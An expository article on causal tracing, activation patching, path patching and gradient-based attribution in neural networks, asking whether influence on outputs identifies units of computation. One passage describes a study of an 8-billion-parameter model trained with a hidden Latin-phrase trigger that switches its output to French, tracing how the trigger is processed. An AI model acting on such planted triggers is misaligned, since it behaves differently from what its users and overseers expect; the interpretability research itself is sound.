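# Causal tracing and attribution: can influence on outputs identify a neural network's units of computation?

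## The parts of a network and what would make one a unit of computation

Causal tracing and attribution measure how much each internal part of a trained neural network affects the network's output. In causal tracing and related techniques, a researcher changes the activity of one part while the network runs and records what happens to the output. In attribution, the researcher usually skips the change and estimates its effect from gradients, the derivatives also used to train the network. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks' internal workings produce their outputs. In their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace the first hints of the current causal work to 2017 and 2018, and its wider popularity to 2020, when Vig and colleagues proposed a way to score the causal importance of neurons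 and attention heads.

Researchers use such scores to say where in a network a computation happens, and many then treat the highest-scoring parts as the units that perform it. To separate that conclusion from the measurement, it helps to distinguish components from units of computation. A component is any part of a network on which a researcher can intervene, such as a layer, a single neuron or a piece of a weight matrix. A unit of computation is a part that carries out a distinct step of the network's computation. Researchers can divide a network into components however they like, but it is an open question whether it has units of computation and whether influence on the output can identify them.

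### A transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns each token a vector called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the network in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the outputs so far. A final matrix turns the last vector into logits, one score for each token that could come next, with higher scores for more probable tokens.

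A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions. A head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j from the stream x_j at each position j. For position i, it then forms a weighted mixture r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j and adds W_O r_i to the stream there. The weights A_ij come from comparing position i with itself and each earlier position. The second part, the MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the stream's size. A neuron is one of the coordinates after the nonlinear function, and its value on a given input is its activation. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

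Since every output goes into a shared sum, a head in an early layer can directly affect a much later layer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore treat the network as a directed graph, with an edge from each component to every later one its output can reach. A circuit is a subset of this graph that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. The size of the graph depends on what counts as a node. The models in their study have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if the nodes are heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are neurons.

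### Watching and intervening

The easiest way to study a component is to record its activation on many inputs and look for a pattern. Researchers often do this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input or output from the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their example. If a probe can accurately predict from one layer's activations whether a chat model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may have no part in producing refusals, because an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

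An intervention separates these cases. The researcher sets the activation to a chosen value, lets the rest of the network recompute, and compares. If m is a number taken from the output, such as the logit of the correct answer, the effect of a component Z on input x is

effect = m(x) − m(x, with Z set to z′),

where z′ is the replacement value. Statisticians call this the indirect effect, since it measures the part of the input's influence that passes through Z.

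In practice, observing a unit's activity and disabling the unit give different answers about how much it matters. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored units in image classifiers by how selectively they fired for one class. The score was the difference between a unit's mean activation on its favourite class and its mean on all others, divided by the sum of the two. They then disabled units one at a time. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage this caused (0.095). In networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), reports that losing one unit often does heavy damage to a few classes, and that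 selectivity predicts this class-by-class damage reasonably well. The two results are compatible, because losing a unit that serves one class in a thousand can ruin that class while lowering overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Averaging over ten classes hides much less, though, and the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 remains a difficulty for the view that selective units are important.

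*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch in both directions in a vision transformer that counts objects. Probes recover the count well from the object tokens in the final layer, but replacing those tokens' activations doesn't change the prediction. In the middle layers, the same replacement does change the prediction, although probes find little count information there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar gap in a language model's True/False answers, where many of the features a probe weighted most heavily had little effect on the answer.

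The size of an effect also depends on the replacement value. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, and three kinds are common. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over many inputs; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, uses 20,000 samples and a separate average for each token position. Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's value on another input, drawn at random. Zero is the simplest choice and the hardest to justify, because an activation of zero has no special meaning, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant,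 such as the fact that all of them are English sentences.

Mean and resampling ablation can give different results. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), mean ablation averages the activations, while resampling ablation averages the effects. Suppose a component's activation is +2 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half, and the next step turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Mean ablation sets the component to 0, a value it never has in normal operation, and the next step gives 0. With resampling, the next step gives 2 half the time and 0 half the time, which averages to 1.

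### Candidates for the unit

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as carving a network "at its joints". The architecture already divides a network into parts such as layers, attention heads and neurons. Early work on image networks treated neurons as the units, much as the neuron doctrine in biology treats the nerve cell as the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Researchers then found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Polysemanticity also occurs in attention heads. Whole layers seem too coarse to be the units, and some representations may be spread over several layers.

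Other candidate units are not built into the architecture. A subspace is a set of directions in activation space, which need not line up with individual neurons. A learned feature is a single direction that represents one property, usually found by training a second network on the activations. A parameter component is one of several pieces that add up to the network's weights.

Researchers moved away from neurons as the units of computation mainly because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress 20 artificial features x into five numbers, h = Wx, and to recover them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were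 active most of the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When most features were zero on most inputs, it stored more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

One such pair shows the mechanism. Let h = x₁ − x₂, and recover the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.8 and both values are recovered correctly. The same holds if only x₂ is active. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3, and the recovered values are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. The network can represent an extra feature this way, but it makes an error whenever the two occur together. This is a good tradeoff when they rarely do. Ablating h removes both features at once, so a large effect shows that something stored there matters, but not which feature it was.

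If ordinary neurons are shared in this way, a neuron's score mixes the effects of many features, so it makes sense to look for the feature directions. Many researchers drew that conclusion, but Li and Subramani still chose neurons over learned alternatives in 2026, and the question is again in dispute. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features lie along the two diagonals of a two-neuron space, both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than dimensions, and a change of axes separates the features perfectly.

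### How influence depends on the axes

Changing the axes also changes the influence scores. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, and h = (3, 1) on some input, so the output is 4. Zero-ablating h₁ lowers the output by 3, and zero-ablating h₂ lowers it by 1. From these scores, a reader would call h₁ important and h₂ minor.

Now describe the same vector in axes rotated by 45 degrees:

u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 ≈ 2.83, v = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 ≈ 1.41.

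The output is √2·u, which is still 4. Ablating u lowers the output by 4, and ablating v doesn't change it, even though v is active. At angle θ the first coordinate contributes 2 + cos 2θ + 2 sin 2θ, which ranges from about −0.24 to 4.24, and the second contributes the rest. At some angle, each contributes 2. The network computes the same function at every angle, and all these measurements are correct.

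One reason to prefer u is that the output depends on h only through u. But if two separate earlier components produce h₁ and h₂, the original axes match how those values arise. Influence on the output is evidence about how the network uses the values, so it can identify u and still miss the two separate steps that produced it.

In an MLP, the nonlinear function distinguishes the original axes from rotated ones because it acts on one coordinate at a time. Take the values (3, −1) before a ReLU. On the original axes, ReLU gives (3, 0), which sums to 3. In the rotated axes the values are 1.41 and 2.83, so ReLU changes neither, and rotating back gives (3, −1), which sums to 2. Rotation has changed the function, so the axes on which the ReLU acts are special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for its directions. They add that features need not lie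 along these axes. The matrix after the nonlinearity only takes weighted sums of the neurons, so the arithmetic of u and v still applies to that step. The nonlinearity is therefore a reason to think that neurons matter to how the values are produced, but it does not make neurons the right parts for describing what later layers do with those values.

No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so the stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour if every matrix that connects to it is rotated to match. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this on a model with 200 million parameters, after adjusting one normalisation step that depended slightly on the axes, and the loss barely changed. But in a typical layer of a trained model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which random directions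 would not do. Models trained with random rotations built in learned just as well and did not have these extremes in the stream. The paper tentatively attributes the extremes to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. So a coordinate of the stream can stand out statistically for reasons that have little to do with the computation.

### What a measured influence might support

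Suppose, then, that a researcher has settled on a division and found a part with a large effect. At least six claims might follow, in rough order of strength:

- The part matters: changing it changes the output on the inputs tested.
- It is necessary: without it, the behaviour fails.
- It is sufficient: with it intact or restored, the behaviour survives the loss or corruption of other parts.
- It carries specific content: its activation stands for one identifiable thing, such as a count or a city, and changing the activation alters the output as changing that thing would.
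- It is the only such part: no other candidate would pass the same tests.
- It is a natural unit: the division that contains it follows the steps of the network's own computation, and does not merely reflect the researcher's choice of axes or grain.

Even in a circuit of three components, a component can be necessary for a behaviour but not sufficient, or sufficient but not necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that is active only if A and B both are. Removing either A or B breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, but restoring A alone in a run where both are corrupted has no effect. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and removing either has no effect because the other still activates C. A researcher who removes components one at a time would then conclude that neither A nor B matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*,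 calls this overdetermination and argues that it makes standard methods systematically miss real causes. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that a component plays no part in the behaviour.

Mueller adds that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived had there been no boulder. Similarly, one component can affect a second component that matters to the output, even though the first has no measurable effect on the output. A map that keeps only components with a large effect on the output leaves out the first component.

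Li and Subramani have direct evidence that a component's importance to a task does not show that its content is specific to that task. They found circuits in five models for each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. When they built circuits from heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit usually did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. But it did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than ablating another task's circuit with one attribution method, and 5.4 points more with the other, because most of these components were important to all the tasks. When they used neurons as nodes, the circuits were specific to their tasks, so whether the same models look modular depends on the size of the components studied. But the neuron circuits varied more between examples of the same task. Neurons common to at least half of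 a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for heads and blocks.

No single experiment can establish that a part is the only one of its kind, because that is a claim about all the alternatives. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, such as "the circuit" where the experiment had found *a* circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) list what a researcher must assume to make the stronger claim after copying activations from one run into another. They must assume that the chosen components cover every causal pathway, that the intervention does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the output measure captures the property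 of interest. Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions in either of their two audits, of 10 and 30 papers. The larger audit used titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the rest of each paper.

The claim that a part is a natural unit is the hardest to test, partly because researchers haven't agreed on a test. The closest they have is a set of criteria in the 2026 version of the survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues. A good part for causal analysis should let an explanation use little of the network (sparsity), cover a wide range of inputs (generality), account for the behaviour in question and little else (selectivity), and stay true to the full model (faithfulness). These are criteria for a good explanation, and two quite different ways of dividing the network could meet them equally well. In the rotation example, u does better than h₁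 and h₂ on sparsity because u alone accounts for the whole output. That would be a good reason to describe the network in terms of u, but it wouldn't show whether adding h₁ and h₂ was one step of the computation or the end of two.

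## Replacing activations in a running model

An ablation can show that a component matters, but it removes everything the component contributes, so it doesn't show which information mattered. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect and copies a component's activation from one run into the other. The output changes only if the activation differs between the two inputs and later components use the difference.

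### Three runs and a score

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find the components that supply the landmark's city, a researcher makes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the Colosseum prompt. The researcher stores the activations and records an output measure m, such as the probability of "Rome".
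2. In the corrupted run, the network processes the Louvre prompt, and m should be much lower.
3. In the patched run, the network processes the Louvre prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from the clean run. Later layers recompute from there, and the researcher records m once more.

The researcher repeats the patched run for each component and scores it by how much of the lost output it restores:

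recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "Rome" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching one MLP. The recovery is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5, so patching this activation restores half of the effect. The scores of different components need not add up to 1. For example, if one layer passes on what it received from the layer before, restoring the residual stream at either layer can recover most of the effect.

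The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that respond to which leader the prompt names. A component that represents only that the answer should be a country has the same activation in both runs, so copying that activation between runs changes nothing and the component scores zero, even if the model could not answer without it.

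### Total, direct and indirect effects

Activation patching applies an older statistical method, causal mediation analysis, to networks. In a standard example, a drug for a disease causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference in health between taking it and not taking it. Its direct effect is the difference it would make if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. Its indirect effect is the difference that the extra aspirin alone would make to patients who don't take the drug. Doctors have to estimate these effects because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher can compute the corresponding effects in a network by rerunning it on the same input.

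Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to language models in a study of gender bias in the 2019 GPT-2 models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held a chosen component at its "nurse" value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" but gave the component its "man" value, as in a patched run.

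In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on a pronoun task as changing all of them. But many of the other heads reduced the effect, so the match doesn't show that they had no influence. Vig and colleagues also patched single coordinates of each layer's output vector, which they call neurons. The separate effects added up to 4.0, while changing all the coordinates together had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that the coordinates reinforce one another, but some of the gap may come from the measure, which is the proportional change in the ratio. If two changes each triple the ratio, each has an effect of 2. Together they multiply it by nine, which is an effect of 8, even if neither affects how the other works.

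### Tracing facts through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to study where a language model stores facts. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). In their method, which they called causal tracing, they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here "Space Needle") instead of using a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and they drew it ten times for each prompt. It reduced the average probability of the correct word from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent, and they report the total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

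They then ran the noisy prompt again and restored the clean residual stream at one token position and one layer, repeating this for every combination of position and layer. Restoration had a large effect in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from there. It also had a large effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring the stream at layer 15 raised the probability of the correct word by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

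Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately to see which were responsible. Restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the best group of MLP outputs raised the probability by 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

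A further experiment tested whether the MLPs use the restored information or are just located in the same layers. It restored the stream at the last subject token but froze the MLPs there at their noisy outputs. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between layers. This is good evidence that the middle MLPs add something the answer depends on, which restoring the stream alone could not have shown.

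From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and outputs memorized properties of it. These outputs accumulate in the stream, and attention in later layers copies the sum to the last token. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact, so their claim is about a region of the network and doesn't make any single layer the unit of storage. They then tested this claim by editing facts into the weights of a single MLP.

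Tracing measures activations, though, whereas storage is a claim about weights. Some individual cases also differ from the averages. The important token was "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Madame" in "Madame de Montesson", rather than the last token of each name.

The same basic pattern also appears in other models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* includes traces of larger GPT-style models, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the experiment on 501 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The result was similar, except that attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Park and Jo traced facts in Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. All four relied on early-to-middle MLPs at the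 last subject token, although the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

### Noising and denoising

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They call the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run, noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising, which includes resampling ablation, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

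The two directions can give opposite results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. In the table, all three have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Circuit | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0, so the test misses A | C falls to 0, so the test detects A |
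| C = A OR B | C rises to 1, so the test detects A | C stays at 1, so the test misses A |

The results for B are the same, and both tests detect C. In real transformers, Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND gates where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where components work in parallel, as with backup heads that take over when others fail.

Searches that test components one at a time can also give different results depending on which component they test first. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a denoising search at an AND gate with inputs A and B and output C. Restoring B first doesn't change the output, so the search discards B as irrelevant but leaves it clean. When the search then restores A, both inputs are clean and C recovers, so it keeps A. If it had started with A, it would have kept B instead.

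Denoising also tends to attribute the effects of earlier components to later ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. Restoring only the neuron recovers the answer because its clean activation already reflects the head's output, but restoring only the head doesn't, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". Noising detects the head, the neuron and both words.

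Fact tracing may be a real case of such disagreement. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs had a large effect, and corrupting them after restoring the stream removed much of the effect. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention had a large effect, but corrupting it removed very little. Choe and colleagues suspect that their corruption did not fully suppress attention. A harsher test, which set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero, supported the importance of attention. An OR gate would also produce this disagreement, if the information carried by early attention reached the output by another route as well. It is also unclear whether Qwen models rely mainly on attention. Choe and colleagues' main example has 1.5 billion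 parameters, and Park and Jo found that early attention was secondary to the MLPs in a version with 7 billion.

### Isolating one connection

Patching a component changes the input of everything downstream, so the component's score combines all the routes by which it affects the output. Path patching changes the input of only one downstream component.

Suppose the stream starts at 1, component f adds 2 to it, and component g squares what it reads and adds the result. Then g reads 3 and adds 9, and the output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. If f would have contributed 0 on the corrupted input, there are three ways to patch it:

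- Replace f's contribution everywhere. Now g reads 1 and adds 1, and the output falls by 10, to 2.
- Replace it only in what g reads. Then g adds 1, but f's own 2 still reaches the output, which falls by 8, to 4.
- Replace it only in what reaches the output directly. Then g still adds 9, and the output falls by 2, to 10.

Ordinary patching reports the 10. Path patching shows that f acts mostly through g.

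Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the method for attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). To measure the path from a head h to a later head r, they ran the model on an original and an altered sentence. They then reran the original with h set to its altered value and every other head held at its original value, and saved the input r would have received. In a last run on the original, they changed only r's input to the saved value and measured the output. The MLPs between h and r recompute, so a "direct" path can pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

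In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. They then feed the original input to the paths that are important under a hypothesis and a different input to the others. If the hypothesis includes every path that matters, the output stays the same.

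Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction, a mechanism that continues repeated text. In the usual account, one head records, at each token, which token came before it. When a token occurs a second time, an induction head in a later layer uses these records to find the token that followed it the first time, and predicts that token. In a two-layer model, the paths in this account explained 28.2 per cent of what the induction heads did. When the researchers added paths in which first-layer heads pass on information about the current token, the figure rose to 48.6 per cent. The usual account was therefore roughly right about which heads interact but left out more than half of the measured effect.

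### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. The altered sentences used three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information needed for the task.

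They worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads with a large direct effect on the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. At each stage, they also examined which tokens the heads attended to (gave large weights) and what they copied. They arrived at 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the correct name and copy it to the output |
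| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (the subject, S) |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal that a name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark each token with the one before it, for the induction heads |

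Together these heads carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left.

Wang and colleagues also used patching to find what the S-inhibition heads convey. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that differed in a controlled way. When the repeated name was a random one in the same position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the name was the same but the first two names had swapped places, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Across six such combinations, the logit difference was roughly 2.31p + 0.99n, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and n is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. These heads therefore mainly convey where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser extent which name it was.

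Wang and colleagues evaluated the whole circuit by comparing it with the full model in three tests. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, and C the circuit. To run C, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's mean output over the altered sentences.

Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

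Completeness requires the circuit and the model to have similar logit differences after the researcher removes the same set of heads K from both, for every choice of K. This test can reveal missing duplicates because, if the model has two parallel mechanisms and the circuit contains only one, removing that one disables the circuit but not the model. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps. However, a search for the worst sets found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's full logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

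Minimality requires that removing each head in the circuit changes the result once some other set of heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but the least important changed the result by only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference. The test removes other heads first because some heads do the same job. For example, removing all three name movers at once lowered the model's logit difference by only 5 per cent.

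Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads that had no backup or negative name movers. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it would look better if faithfulness were the only test. It did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes, but when they searched for the worst sets, they found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Neither circuit passed every test.

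The study also did not test the MLPs, which it left in place throughout. Removing any one MLP except the first did little damage, but removing all of them after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so the 26 heads are at most the attention part of the mechanism.

### Which claims patching can support

GPT-2 small is now a very old model, but researchers still use this task as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). They also apply patching to larger models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 200 papers and treats locating components as the first step toward changing the model.

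Recent studies tend to make narrower claims from patching. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which a comment or function name could contradict the code, such as a comment with the word "even" where the code selects odd numbers. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they patched the residual stream between consistent and contradictory versions, in both directions. When the models predicted a program's output, the signal that shifted the answer was at the changed tokens in early layers, at a few intermediate tokens in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. Abdelsalam and colleagues present this as a way to narrow down where to look next and do not claim to have found the parts that resolve the contradiction.

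Patching in either direction can show that a component matters for the chosen prompts when the rest of the network is intact, and noising can show that it is necessary under those conditions. Denoising can show that a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the answer, but only with the rest of the network there to use it. This is also true of a component that only passes the answer on.

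In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give an example of how misleading a ranking by recovery could be. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Restoring the last MLP recovered 62 per cent of the switch, while no single head in the early layers recovered more than about 3 per cent. Yet those heads together combined the nine tokens into a signal, which the last MLP only turned into French words. Restoring individual MLPs in the layers between gave negative scores, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to putting a clean activation among corrupted ones. The signal was still present in those layers, because corrupting the stream at the last position in any layer removed the switch.

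Patching can also support claims about content if the researcher varies one property at a time and the output changes as expected for that property. The experiments on the S-inhibition heads used this method, and their result is much more informative than a high score for those heads would have been.

Replacing activations does not show that a part is the only one of its kind. The 13-head and 26-head circuits reproduced much the same behaviour, and a search by denoising can return A or B depending on the order of its tests. The method also does not show that a part is a natural unit, because the researcher decides what to patch before the first run. Meng and colleagues restored ten MLPs at a time, so their result could reflect either ten separate steps that each add a little or a single step that the ten layers carry out together.

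## Estimating influence from gradients and searching for circuits automatically

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every component and every pair of prompts. This is practical for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but the same model has 32,491 edges between heads, MLPs, input and output (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). At the level of single neurons, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Researchers have therefore automated the search for circuits, and they usually also estimate the effects of interventions from gradients instead of running each one.

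### Pruning one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search without giving up real interventions. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges in turn:

1. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted run.
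2. It measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
3. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

One test of ACDC was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's circuit included all five types of component in theirs.

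ACDC tests edges by intervening on them directly, which avoids approximation error but requires a forward pass for each edge tested. It is also sensitive to its settings. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, it did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

### A first-order estimate

Attribution patching, a method that Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effects of all components at once. Let a be a component's activation in the clean run and a′ its activation in the corrupted run, and treat the output measure m as a function of that activation alone. Over a small change, a smooth function stays close to its tangent, so

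m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a,

with the gradient taken at a. The effect of patching is then

m(a) − m(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a.

For vectors, the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. One backward pass, the step that computes gradients during training, gives ∂m/∂a for every activation in the network. So two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every component's effect for a pair of prompts.

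The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the output is min(1, a), which rises with a up to 1 and then stays flat. If a is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the true effect is 1 − 0 = 1. At a = 3 the gradient is 0, so the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0. At a = 0 the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3.

Integrated gradients, a 2017 technique for scoring a network's inputs, averages the gradient along the straight line between the two values. Between 0 and 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1. This is exactly right, because adding up a function's slope along a path always gives its total change. In practice, researchers average over a few points, which reintroduces some error. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2,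 1.8, 2.4 and 3), only the first falls on the rising part, so the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

### Circuits from gradient scores

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the first-order estimate to edges. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the edge from u to v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input, then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. Computing all the scores for a pair of prompts still takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

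Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand, and EAP matched those circuits better on two of them. Yet EAP's scores were poor estimates of the effects of real patching. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the R² between the two was only 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52. EAP can still pick the right edges if it ranks the important ones near the top, even when their exact scores are wrong. The comparison is also lenient because hand-found circuits are themselves imperfect, as the researchers acknowledge. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

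EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its output measure. In the clean run, the divergence from the full model is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero.

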